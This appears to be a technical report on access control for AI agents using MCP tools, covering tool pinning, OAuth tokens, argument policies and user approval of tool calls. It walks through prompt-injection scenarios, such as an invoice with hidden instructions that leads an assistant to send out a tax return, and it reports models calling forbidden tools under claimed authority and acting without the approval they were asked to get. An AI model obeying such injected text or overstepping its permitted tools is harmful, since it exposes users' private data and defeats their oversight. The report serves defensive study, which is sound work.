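Suppose the invoice firm's server starts saving a copy of every invoice and selling the contents. The name, description and input format of `read_invoice` stay the same, so the hash does too. The host never receives the server's code, so it can't check the code for changes. Sending test invoices wouldn't reveal the change either, because the server would still return the right supplier, amount and due date.

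OpenAI acknowledges this limit. It keeps the approved definition but no copy of the server's code, and warns developers that changes to a server take effect before any scan can find them.

With a local server, the host can also pin the code by recording the package's exact version and a hash of its files. Docker (2025) ties each MCP server it builds for its catalogue to one commit, a recorded state of the source code. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have stayed on it until someone approved the next version, and a reviewer comparing the two would have had one new line to check.

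Pinning code also preserves its flaws. Someone who pinned Langflow to a version before 1.13.0 would still have the login bypass that 1.13.0 fixed. Someone has to watch for security updates to pinned code, and the illustrator is unlikely to do that.

Iqbal and colleagues suggest that platforms host plugin code themselves, as app stores do, so that they can review every update. This could work for `read_invoice`, which only extracts a few fields from a document. It would help less with an airline's booking tool, because the platform could host a small connector but the airline would still run the booking system.

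### Attested admission

A proposal from May 2026 adds signed statements to the admission decision. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes how it works in Enclawed, agent software from Metere's own company:

- **Signed statement.** The server publishes a short document at a fixed web address. It states the server's identity, publisher and version, and a clearance level for how sensitive the data it handles may be. It can also list the addresses at which it is valid. Someone the host trusts signs the document with a private key.
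- **Pinned trust root.** The host holds a list of public keys and the clearance levels that each key may vouch for. In its strict mode, it locks the list at startup so that nobody can add a key while it is running.
- **Closed list of tools.** The operator names the permitted tools on each server. The host refuses a call to any other tool before sending anything over the network, whatever the server advertises.
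- **Audit record.** The host logs its admission decisions and its refusals of tools. Each entry depends on a hash of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain.

Before admitting a server, the host checks that the signing key is on its list, hasn't expired and is authorized to sign for the stated level. It then verifies the signature and checks that the level is high enough for the task and that the signed document permits the server's address. Any failure blocks the connection in strict mode, but in open mode it only triggers a warning, and the host can choose to connect anyway.

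Metere built the scheme to use Google's Gmail server without exposing every tool Google might offer, such as one that deletes messages. But Google publishes no signed statement of this kind, so for Gmail, Enclawed skips that check and relies on its own signed extension, which names the server and the permitted tools. The closed list therefore provides most of the protection for Gmail.

In one test, a language model generated 27,025 distinct tool names meant to get past the list and 14,378 forged statements. The host refused them all. The test is a useful check for programming errors but only weak evidence of security, since a list that requires an exact match rejects every other name by construction, and the model had no private key to sign with. Metere learned more from a smaller set of tests, which revealed that an earlier version didn't properly tie a statement to the server's address.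 For this reason, a statement can now list the addresses where it is valid.

If the keys are safe and the host is sound, the strict mode guarantees that a trusted party vouched for each server and that the model can reach only the listed tools. Enclawed's own extensions, like the one for Gmail, take the place of the server's statement. The strict mode doesn't guarantee that the signer examined the code, or that the server still behaves as it did when the statement was signed. The statements have no expiry date of their own, and there is not yet an online way to revoke a compromised key.

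The closed list also contains only names, so `read_invoice` would stay on it even if its description changed to include a request for the whole email thread. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor, which would compare each tool with a stored baseline, much as pinning does. The audit record also wouldn't show what an approved tool received, because it covers only admissions and refusals.

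### Is review worth what it costs?

Most of the work of passing review is the same for every developer, so it is hardest on small ones. The firm behind `read_invoice` would need a verified identity, a privacy policy, eight test cases and a video before it could appear in ChatGPT's directory. OpenAI doesn't say how long review takes and doesn't accept requests to speed it up. A volunteer can't list a connector for someone else's service, even if the connector is good and the service's owner never made one. Review also leaves users with fewer tools and slower updates, and some will look for a way around it. OpenAI lets people with the right permissions connect an unreviewed server after ticking a box to acknowledge the risk.

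In return, review should stop some attacks. A person who reads the whole definition will probably spot the currency converter that asks for the client list, and pinning prevents someone from adding that request later. The ban on unofficial connectors would probably have kept out postmark-mcp from its first version, when a reviewer would have found nothing wrong in its code. Critics of the ban have to weigh that protection against the exclusion of honest volunteers, since the same rule causes both.

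Other attacks would get through review. The checks OpenAI lists focus on definitions and test cases, which would be unlikely to reveal Langflow's login bypass. The attack that hides instructions in an invoice works using only legitimate, approved tools. OpenAI doesn't publish how many malicious submissions it has caught, so the benefit of review is hard to weigh numerically against its drawbacks.

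Pinning tool definitions seems worthwhile on every host, because the host does the work and developers notice only when they change something. Full review is easiest to justify for tools that receive private documents or act on someone's accounts. A verified publisher and a pinned definition might be enough for a tool that returns the weather for a given city, if it were the only tool connected. In the illustrator's assistant, those checks may not be enough, because the tool's results would go to a model that can also call `send_mail`.

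## How are permissions set and enforced for each tool call?

Even after a tool is approved for the model to use, not every call to it is acceptable. For example, an approved `send_mail` tool can be used to reply to a supplier or to send a tax return to a thief. Access control sets rules for who may call which tool with what arguments, and software outside the model enforces them.

### What a decision has to take into account

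In symbols, a complete access decision is a function

$$\text{decide}(u, a, t, x, c) \in \{\text{allow},\ \text{block},\ \text{ask the user}\}$$

where *u* is the person on whose behalf the agent acts, *a* is the agent (the model and its host), *t* is the tool, *x* is the set of arguments and *c* is the context, such as the task the person set. A system that checks only one of these will allow calls it shouldn't.

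| The system checks only | A call it would wrongly allow |
|---|---|
| The person | Text hidden in an invoice gets the assistant to email out the illustrator's tax return. The illustrator has every right to read and send that file. |
| The agent | Two people share an approved assistant, and it reads one person's mail for the other. |
| The tool | `send_mail`, which the illustrator needs for replies to suppliers, sends the client list to a stranger. |
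| The arguments | A stranger asks the invoice firm's server for a stored invoice, using a valid invoice number. |
| The context | The illustrator has asked for bookkeeping, so the host lets through every call during that task, including one that wipes the ledger. |

The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), describes a real case in which users of the GitHub MCP server gave it blanket access to act for them on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private project and publish its contents in a public one. A check on the server alone would have allowed this, because the users had approved the server. Preventing it would have required a rule that checked which project each call read or wrote.

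No single program in an MCP system has all five pieces of information. A server can identify the person, but it has access only to the calls that reach it. The host has information about the task and the other tools, but not about which records on the server belong to which customer. Both therefore have to check each call, and MCP's authorization rules cover the server's checks.

### From a refused request to a token

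MCP builds on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act on a person's account with another service without learning the password. After the person agrees, an authorization server issues the program an access token, a string that the service accepts as proof of permission.

Suppose the invoice firm begins to store processed invoices in customer accounts, so its MCP server has to know who is calling. Under the current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the exchange runs like this:

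1. The client inside the host sends a request without a token. The firm's server refuses it with status code 401 and gives the address of a metadata file. It should also name the permissions that the request needs.
2. The client fetches the file, which identifies the authorization server the firm relies on. The client then fetches that server's own metadata to learn where to send the user and where to collect a token.
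3. The client obtains an ID. It may already have one, or it can use the address of a web document that describes it. An older method, in which any client can register itself automatically, remains only for compatibility.
4. The client opens the illustrator's browser at the authorization server. Its request lists the permissions it wants, called scopes, such as `invoices:read`. A `resource` parameter gives the address of the firm's MCP server. The illustrator logs in and agrees.
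5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. Each time, the firm's server checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server, and that its scopes cover the operation.

The code in step 5 passes through the browser, where an attacker might intercept it. The client therefore generates a secret before step 4 and sends only its hash. It reveals the secret itself in step 5, when it collects the token, so an attacker who has only the code can't get the token.

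Scopes apply least privilege by limiting what each token allows. If the illustrator later asks the assistant to delete an old invoice, the firm's server refuses with status code 403 and names the missing scope, perhaps `invoices:delete`. The client then asks the authorization server for a token that covers both the old scopes and the new one.

The server's author determines how narrow the first token is. If the first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's metadata. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client can't determine which scopes it needs. It also warns server authors against publishing every possible scope in the metadata, because a stolen token would then give access to everything, and against treating a scope as sufficient permission by itself. A token with `invoices:read` shouldn't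 let the illustrator read another customer's invoices, and only the firm's own code can check that.

### Why a server may not pass its token on

Suppose the firm's server can also file invoices with the illustrator's online accounting service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the client's token to that service, even though this would be the easiest way to build the feature. The firm's server has to reject any token that the authorization server didn't issue for it, and it needs a separate token for the accounting service.

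If servers forwarded tokens, the accounting service might enforce its limits against the wrong program and log the calls under the wrong source. The larger danger is that when a token works at several services, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

Tying each token to one server also protects against malicious servers. Suppose the illustrator adds a malicious server whose metadata lists the accounting service's authorization server. The illustrator sees a genuine login page and approves access, and the client sends the new token to the malicious server. With the `resource` parameter, that token carries the malicious server's address, so the accounting service should refuse it. In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) began requiring clients to send the parameter, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens. The parameter helps only if the authorization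 server supports it, which MCP can't guarantee.

Separate tokens don't remove every danger, because the firm's server now holds authority of its own at the accounting service. An attacker can turn it into a confused deputy if it uses one fixed client ID there for all its customers:

1. The illustrator connects the accounting service through the firm's server and agrees on the accounting service's consent page. The accounting service leaves a cookie in the illustrator's browser, recording consent for the firm's client ID.
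2. The attacker registers a new client with the firm's server and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send the code.
3. The attacker sends the illustrator a link that starts the login process for this new client.
4. The illustrator clicks. The accounting service recognises the firm's ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page.
5. The firm's server sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the accounting service through the firm's server, as the illustrator.

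This attack doesn't reveal any passwords. The accounting service receives the same client ID as before and cannot detect that a different client is behind it, much as Tymshare's operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write.

Model Context Protocol therefore requires a server in this position to show its own consent page for each new client before sending the user to the other service. The page must name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the code. The server must also remember which clients each user has approved.

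### Optional rules and uneven use

Authorization is optional in MCP. A server that offers it over the web SHOULD follow the rules above. A local server that exchanges messages directly with the host SHOULD NOT follow them, and instead takes its credentials from its environment, for example from a key that the user has put in a settings file. The rules require naming the target server and checking the token, but only recommend short-lived access tokens.

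In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for live remote servers and found 7,973. About 41% exposed their tools without any authentication, 30% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or key. The 41% figure may overstate the risk, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations. However, one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, with more than 5,000 records of names, addresses and phone numbers.

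Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth, and all had at least one flaw. Almost 97% had flaws in client self-registration, which the July 2026 specification keeps only for compatibility. The 119 probably aren't typical, because the researchers chose only servers that allow self-registration and had to leave out 316 where strict company controls blocked access.

Other counts of OAuth are lower. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked it. The two samples differ too much to show a trend. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, examined more than 5,200 open-source servers for the security company Astrix and found OAuth in 8.5% and long-lived fixed secrets in 53%. Many open-source servers run locally, where MCP's rules discourage OAuth, so some of them lack it by design. Fixed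 secrets are still a weaker control, because they work for anyone who copies them until someone revokes them.

### One login, many callers

Even a server that requires a login can fail to distinguish between callers. Suppose the firm's server requires the illustrator to log in to the accounting service and stores the resulting token in one shared variable. When another customer calls the same tool, the server uses the stored token, which is still valid, and returns the illustrator's accounts.

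Huang, Dai and colleagues call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (March 2026), which examines the code of 6,137 MCP servers written in Python or JavaScript. Their program traces each path from a tool call to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for an authorization check that applies to that call. If the code is unclear, the program runs the tool and checks whether the operation succeeds.

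They judged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, insecure. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

| How the server handles authorization | Servers |
|---|---|
| It checks nothing | 1,279 |
| It checks once, stores the result and reuses it for later calls | 242 |
| It checks while running, but relies on shared memory or skips some tools | 1,639 |

Some servers appear in more than one row. The same breakdown lists 2,554 secure servers, for a total of only 5,400. If the others dropped out of the analysis, the insecure share would be 53%. The program also missed 8% to 10% of authorization logic in the researchers' own tests, which may have made some secure servers look insecure. Even among servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, only 35% were secure.

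The study's main limitation is that it examined code, while the attack requires a stranger who can reach a running server. A local server that connects only to the illustrator's host has one user, so storing that user's login may be reasonable. The 46.4% is therefore the share of servers that would be unsafe with several callers, and the share that strangers can attack today is probably smaller.

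One server logged in to Slack at startup with a powerful token and then acted for anyone who called its tools. Another passed its arguments straight to Git without checking the caller, and some Git settings can make it run other commands. Among 87 projects with more than 1,000 stars, Huang and colleagues found eight with flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

The researchers blame the servers' developers, not the MCP specification. The NSA puts more of the blame on the protocol, which leaves each developer to tie a session to an identity. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 version has since removed protocol-level sessions, but a developer can still keep everyone's access in one variable. The official remedy is for the server to store data under a user ID taken from the verified token, and never to accept an identifier from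 the caller as proof of identity. This is sound advice, but a server without authorization has no verified token to take the ID from.

### Access rules that exist only in the prompt

The invoice firm can tell from a valid token that the illustrator agreed to let this assistant in, but not whether the illustrator wants this particular call. The host has to decide that, and the easiest way is to write the rules into the system prompt and rely on the model to follow them.

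In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala tested this in May 2026 with a registry of 507 tools and 200 tasks. Each task gave a model a role, such as analytics, and prompted it to use a tool from another area, such as payments. Some requests named the forbidden action, while others implied it, claimed special authority, or began with a harmless step. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools at once.

Uppala compared three arrangements. In the first, the model got all the tools and no guidance. In the second, the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy between the model and the tools removed the definitions of forbidden tools before the model saw them. The table shows how often the model chose a forbidden tool in each.

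| Model | No guidance | Rules in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5. When a user of the analytics agent claimed to be the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent refund, the model chose the refund tool. In tasks like this, it chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% of the time with the rules in its prompt.

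These rates probably overstate the risk, because Uppala's main test forced the model to call a tool every time. A follow-up let the models decline, with the rules still only in the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99 of 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, but the two smaller models called a tool for most of them. All three are small models, and stronger ones may follow such rules better. Even so, an operator who relies on the prompt has to measure compliance again for every model and can never assume it is complete.

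### What the zero guarantees

The proxy controls access using attributes. Each tool has a tag, such as `payments`, and each agent carries a signed token containing its role. A policy file lists the tags that each role may use. When the agent requests its list of tools, the proxy returns only those with a permitted tag. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks permission again, in case the model has invented the tool's name or copied it from injected text.

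The zero therefore follows from the design, as with Metere's closed list of tools. It holds for any model and any request, provided that the code is correct, nobody has stolen the key that signs the roles, and the tools have the right tags. The tests confirm that the code worked correctly on the 200 tasks, typically adding 1.5 milliseconds to each request for a list of tools. Uppala adds that the proxy doesn't cover malicious descriptions in the registry or an agent that hands its task to another agent with wider permissions.

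The proxy's largest gap is that it doesn't prevent misuse of permitted tools. A payments agent is allowed to use the refund tool, so the proxy would let it refund the wrong customer. The illustrator's assistant needs all five of its tools at some point, and a proxy that allowed all five would not protect against the invoice with hidden instructions.

Removing tools can also affect how often a model succeeds on legitimate requests. On 140 such requests, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded slightly more often with the proxy than with the rules in its prompt (82% against 78%), while Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded less often (49% against 61%). The proxy never refused a permitted call, so Uppala attributes the differences to how each model chooses from a shorter list of tools.

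### The official advice

The NSA recommends that systems go beyond a list of tools and check the arguments of every call against a strict format, a range of expected values and the purpose of the call. In its example, someone asks an assistant to do a calculation that looks valid, but manipulates an extra argument so that the tool also accesses files. The NSA also advises blocking arguments whose source is unclear, denying each server access to files and networks it doesn't need, and logging every call with its exact arguments and the identities involved.

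The NSA criticizes MCP's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees" and notes that the protocol has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. The NSA's guidance refers to the November 2025 specification, so its warnings about stolen sessions don't fully apply to the current version. Its main criticism still holds because authorization remains optional.

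The NSA's advice is for organisations with security staff, and the NSA doesn't measure how much any of it helps. The illustrator couldn't write these rules for each task, so another person or a program would have to.

### Rules on arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, for example "allow `send_mail` when the recipient is this address". Ordinary code then compares every call with the rules. It checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

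The policy model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before any email or web page enters its input, so an attacker has had no chance to influence it. Many tasks need more than the first policy allows, so the model may propose a change after a tool returns a result, when its input may include an attacker's text.

Progent handles this by separating changes that take permissions away from changes that add them. If $A(P)$ is the set of all calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

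$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

which means that it allows nothing the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, decides whether this holds for every possible argument. Any other change needs approval, which can come from a person or from a fixed setting. An attacker who fools the policy model can still propose new permissions but can't bring them into force unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with injected instructions.

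| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| Changes allowed, all new permissions approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and all new permissions | 0% |

On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with automatic approval. The solver's guarantee had no effect in this set-up because any new permission went through, so the improvement came from the quality of the policies that GPT-4o wrote. The drop is impressive for what Shi and colleagues intended as a worst case, but it is a measured result, not a proof.

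With Progent, agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without it, with at most a marginal loss for some models. Under attack, they completed more tasks with Progent than without it. A simpler defence in the same comparison removed whole tools before the task began. Agents completed fewer tasks with this defence than with Progent, and it stopped fewer attacks, because it had to allow a tool for every purpose or for none. This comparison is the best evidence here that rules should cover a tool's arguments as well as its name.

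Only 6% of policy changes added permissions and so would have needed a person's approval. The burden on a user also depends on how many changes a task produces and how carefully people read such requests.

Most of the attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. The 3.9% understates this weakness on an open host, where anyone can publish such a tool. The benchmarks' attackers also didn't adapt to the defence, and Nasr and colleagues' tests of other defences showed that this can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

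*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that a hostile tool result may loosen the rules when they change. The solver largely addresses the second objection, as long as the approver doesn't accept everything. The first remains, because a solver can compare two policies but can't determine whether either fits the task. Progent also has a proxy mode that needs no changes to the agent but doesn't cover tools built into the product. For the illustrator, the proxy could check calls to `read_invoice` and miss calls to a built-in `send_mail`.

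### A policy for the illustrator's invoices

When the illustrator asks the assistant to enter December's invoices in the ledger, the host could apply this policy, in a simplified form of Progent's notation:

```text
allow search_mail   when since == "2026-12-01"
allow read_file     when path == "accounts/ledger.csv"
allow write_file    when path == "accounts/ledger.csv" and mode == "append"
allow read_invoice  when document.length <= 10000
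```

Suppose one invoice contains the hidden instructions from earlier, and the model falls for them.

| Call | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `search_mail` for messages since 1 December | Runs |
| `read_file` on a tax return | Blocked, wrong path |
| `send_mail` to the attacker | Blocked, no rule allows it |
| `write_file` replacing the whole ledger | Blocked, wrong mode |
| `write_file` adding a line with an inflated amount | Runs |
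| `read_invoice` with a private email in place of an invoice | Runs |

The policy stops the theft of the tax return even though the model is fully deceived. It also stops the model from accidentally overwriting the ledger. Exact paths are safer here than patterns, because a rule that allowed any path beginning with `accounts/` might accept `accounts/../taxes/2025.pdf`, which leads out of the folder.

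The policy allows the inflated payment because it cannot check the amount against what the supplier is owed. A limit on amounts would catch gross errors but not a modest overcharge, which would look like any other bill.

The private email gets through because `document` accepts any text up to the length limit, so the model could send the illustrator's correspondence to the invoice firm one message at a time. Blocking this would require tracking data from one tool to the next, to determine whether the text in `document` came from an invoice or a private message. A log of the kind the NSA recommends would record the exact text of each call, so the illustrator could find out afterwards what the model had sent.

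## Can users be relied on to approve what tools do?

Many hosts ask the user to approve a call before it runs, rather than leaving the illustrator to find a bad one in the log afterward. This helps only if people read the request and can tell whether the call is bad.

Hosts can ask for approval at different moments. When the illustrator connects the invoice firm's server, the host can ask for consent to the whole tool, before anyone knows what the model will use it for. It can also ask about each call, when the arguments are known but the illustrator is busy with something else. Or the illustrator can give standing approval to a class of calls, such as reading any file in the accounts folder, which saves clicks but also covers calls the illustrator didn't foresee.

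Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", but under "Needs approval" it once created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner conclude that a model sometimes makes the approval decision itself without telling the user, and that the user can prevent this only by blocking the tool.

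### What the approval screen leaves out

To judge a tool call, a person needs to know what it will do, where any data will go, whether the task requires it and whether it can be undone. Approval screens usually show the tool's name or command and some of its arguments. For `send_mail`, the recipient and the text are most of what the person needs to know. For `read_invoice`, the screen can show that the document is going to the firm, but not what the firm does with it. People who used postmark-mcp could have checked every email before approving it and still not seen the second recipient that the tool added.

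MCP's annotations, in which a server describes its own tools, could fill part of this gap. They hint at whether a tool only reads, makes destructive changes, can safely be called again with the same input, or deals with the outside world. If a hint is missing, hosts should assume the riskier answer. But a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files.

A March blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that no host showed annotations in its approval prompts. Hosts mostly used annotations to decide whether to ask for approval, and most hosts trusted any server the user had installed. A false "read-only" annotation could therefore lead a host to run a tool without asking the user.

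Even an accurate label describes only one tool. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But the theft of the illustrator's tax return begins with a read that looks harmless and ends with a call to `send_mail`.

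### The Android precedent

Phones had this problem earlier. In 2012, *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues) studied a system that asked for consent only at installation. After pressing "Download", users saw a list of everything the app could access, and could accept the whole list or cancel.

The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

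Most survey respondents claimed to have cancelled an installation because of permissions at least once, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a case in detail. The 48% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey who said they read agents' requests carefully may therefore be too high a figure. Even in that survey, 34% said they skimmed requests, 21% said they approved them by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

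Android's install-time permission list was easier to ignore than a prompt about a specific tool call, because users saw it before the app had done anything. But they saw it only once per app, while a coding agent can ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the prompts, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented, but they may have disliked the design rather than seen a danger.

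Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic wants people to use its automatic alternative. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people may take more care with their own files. But real users also take shortcuts that the study left out. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

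Experienced users seem to shift their attention from approving each action to watching the agent work and stopping it when something goes wrong. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that they turned on automatic approval more often than other users, but also interrupted the agent more often. This is still supervision, though an interruption may come too late to stop an email from being sent.

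Hosts can also ask users for approval less often by running code in a sandbox, which limits the files and network the code can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's own use. It doesn't report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### When users write the rules

Standing approval might avoid fatigue by letting people decide once, when they can think clearly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly about a trip.

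One group had to approve every action. For another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Questions per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
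| User approves each action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model refers some to the user | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| User's own standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The standing rules did worst because participants set 114 of 140 to "ask" and then usually said yes. Every private-data action in the simulated day was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything users had asked for, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. The standing-rules group reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups did.

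Some of these approvals may have been sensible. When users approved each action, 88% agreed to an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan's participants also refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. A bad request would be easier to notice in Yan's study because the simulated day was short, the descriptions were in plain language and included the recipient or amount, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

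### A second model as the approver

The main alternative is to have another model check the agent's calls, as Claude's auto mode does. In Claude Code, it works like this:

1. Fixed rules let through tools that can't change anything, as well as edits to files inside the project.
2. A classifier gives a quick yes or no on everything else, leaning towards blocking.
3. If it flags a call, the classifier looks at the same information again and reasons before it decides.
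4. If the block stands, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read tool results, so instructions hidden in an invoice can't reach it directly. It doesn't read the agent's explanations either, so they can't influence its decision.

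In Anthropic's March tests, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the reasoning step cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The table gives Anthropic's published rates for the whole system. Each test measured only one of these two kinds of error.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
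|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% | – |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7% | – |

With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 7%, down from 12%, partly reflects attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier.

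The classifier did far better than the testers on the same commands. It let through 116, of which the testers caught six, so a tired human checking commands after the classifier would have added little. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in it on every plan, and a project's settings file can't switch it on. That restriction makes sense, because otherwise a stranger's project could change who approves its commands.

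### Rules that only the user knows

Those tests mostly used actions that look dangerous to anyone. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one case, a user asks an agent to clear out old files from some experiments, and the agent proposes an ordinary delete command that would also remove a colleague's files.

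On such tasks, the automatic approvers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code let through 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones. The benchmark is ambiguous by design, so these aren't rates for everyday work, and the Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions. When the researchers resubmitted those 24, the number let through varied between 10 and 16.

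The reason for the misses matters more than the rates. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then stated one limit on the agent's scope in each request, such as deleting only the user's own files, and had the approvers judge the same actions again.

| Approver | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
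|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model did not remove the need to state the scope. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to reduce Claude Code's misses to one, but only because it refused to give a verdict whenever the check reached the reasoning step, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. When the scope was stated from the start, the agents themselves proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

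The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users will forget things. Even with these statements, Codex sometimes judged that an action lacked authorization but approved it because the harm seemed small. Approvers that don't read tool results also can't tell whose job a bare ID number refers to. Showing them the results would help, but it would also expose them to injected text.

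Anthropic found something similar when it examined cases its own classifier had missed. In most of them, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user said earlier authorised the action. This is the best argument for keeping the user involved, because a model can recognise a deletion but only the user knows whether they wanted it. But it supports asking about a task's limits at the start more than asking about every call.

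### Which actions merit a question

Suppose *p* is the chance that the user doesn't want an action, *q* the chance that they notice when asked, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p\,q\,L > c$$

In Anthropic's experiment, *q* fell from about 17% to 5% as prompts accumulated, which made the same prompt less than a third as useful. Unnecessary prompts therefore make the important ones less effective. If the user can easily undo an action, *L* is small, and a record with an undo button is more useful than a prompt. Systems should save prompts for actions that are irreversible, public or costly.

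People seem to pay more attention to riskier actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. When Yan's participants were asked to approve each action, they refused the public post most often (79%). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

For the illustrator's bookkeeping, the host could divide the work like this:

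| Action | What the host does |
|---|---|
| Search December's mail, read the ledger | Runs it |
| Add lines to the ledger | Runs it and keeps the old version |
| Send three invoices to the firm through `read_invoice` | Asks once, listing the documents |
| Reply to a regular supplier | Waits a minute, with a button to cancel |
| Email a file to a new address | Asks, showing the address and the file |
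| Replace the ledger with no backup | Asks, showing what would be lost |

The delay before the email follows Yan's suggestion of a short countdown for reversible actions. If the illustrator approves several emails to the same new address, the host could offer a standing rule for that address, but it shouldn't create one unasked. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference.

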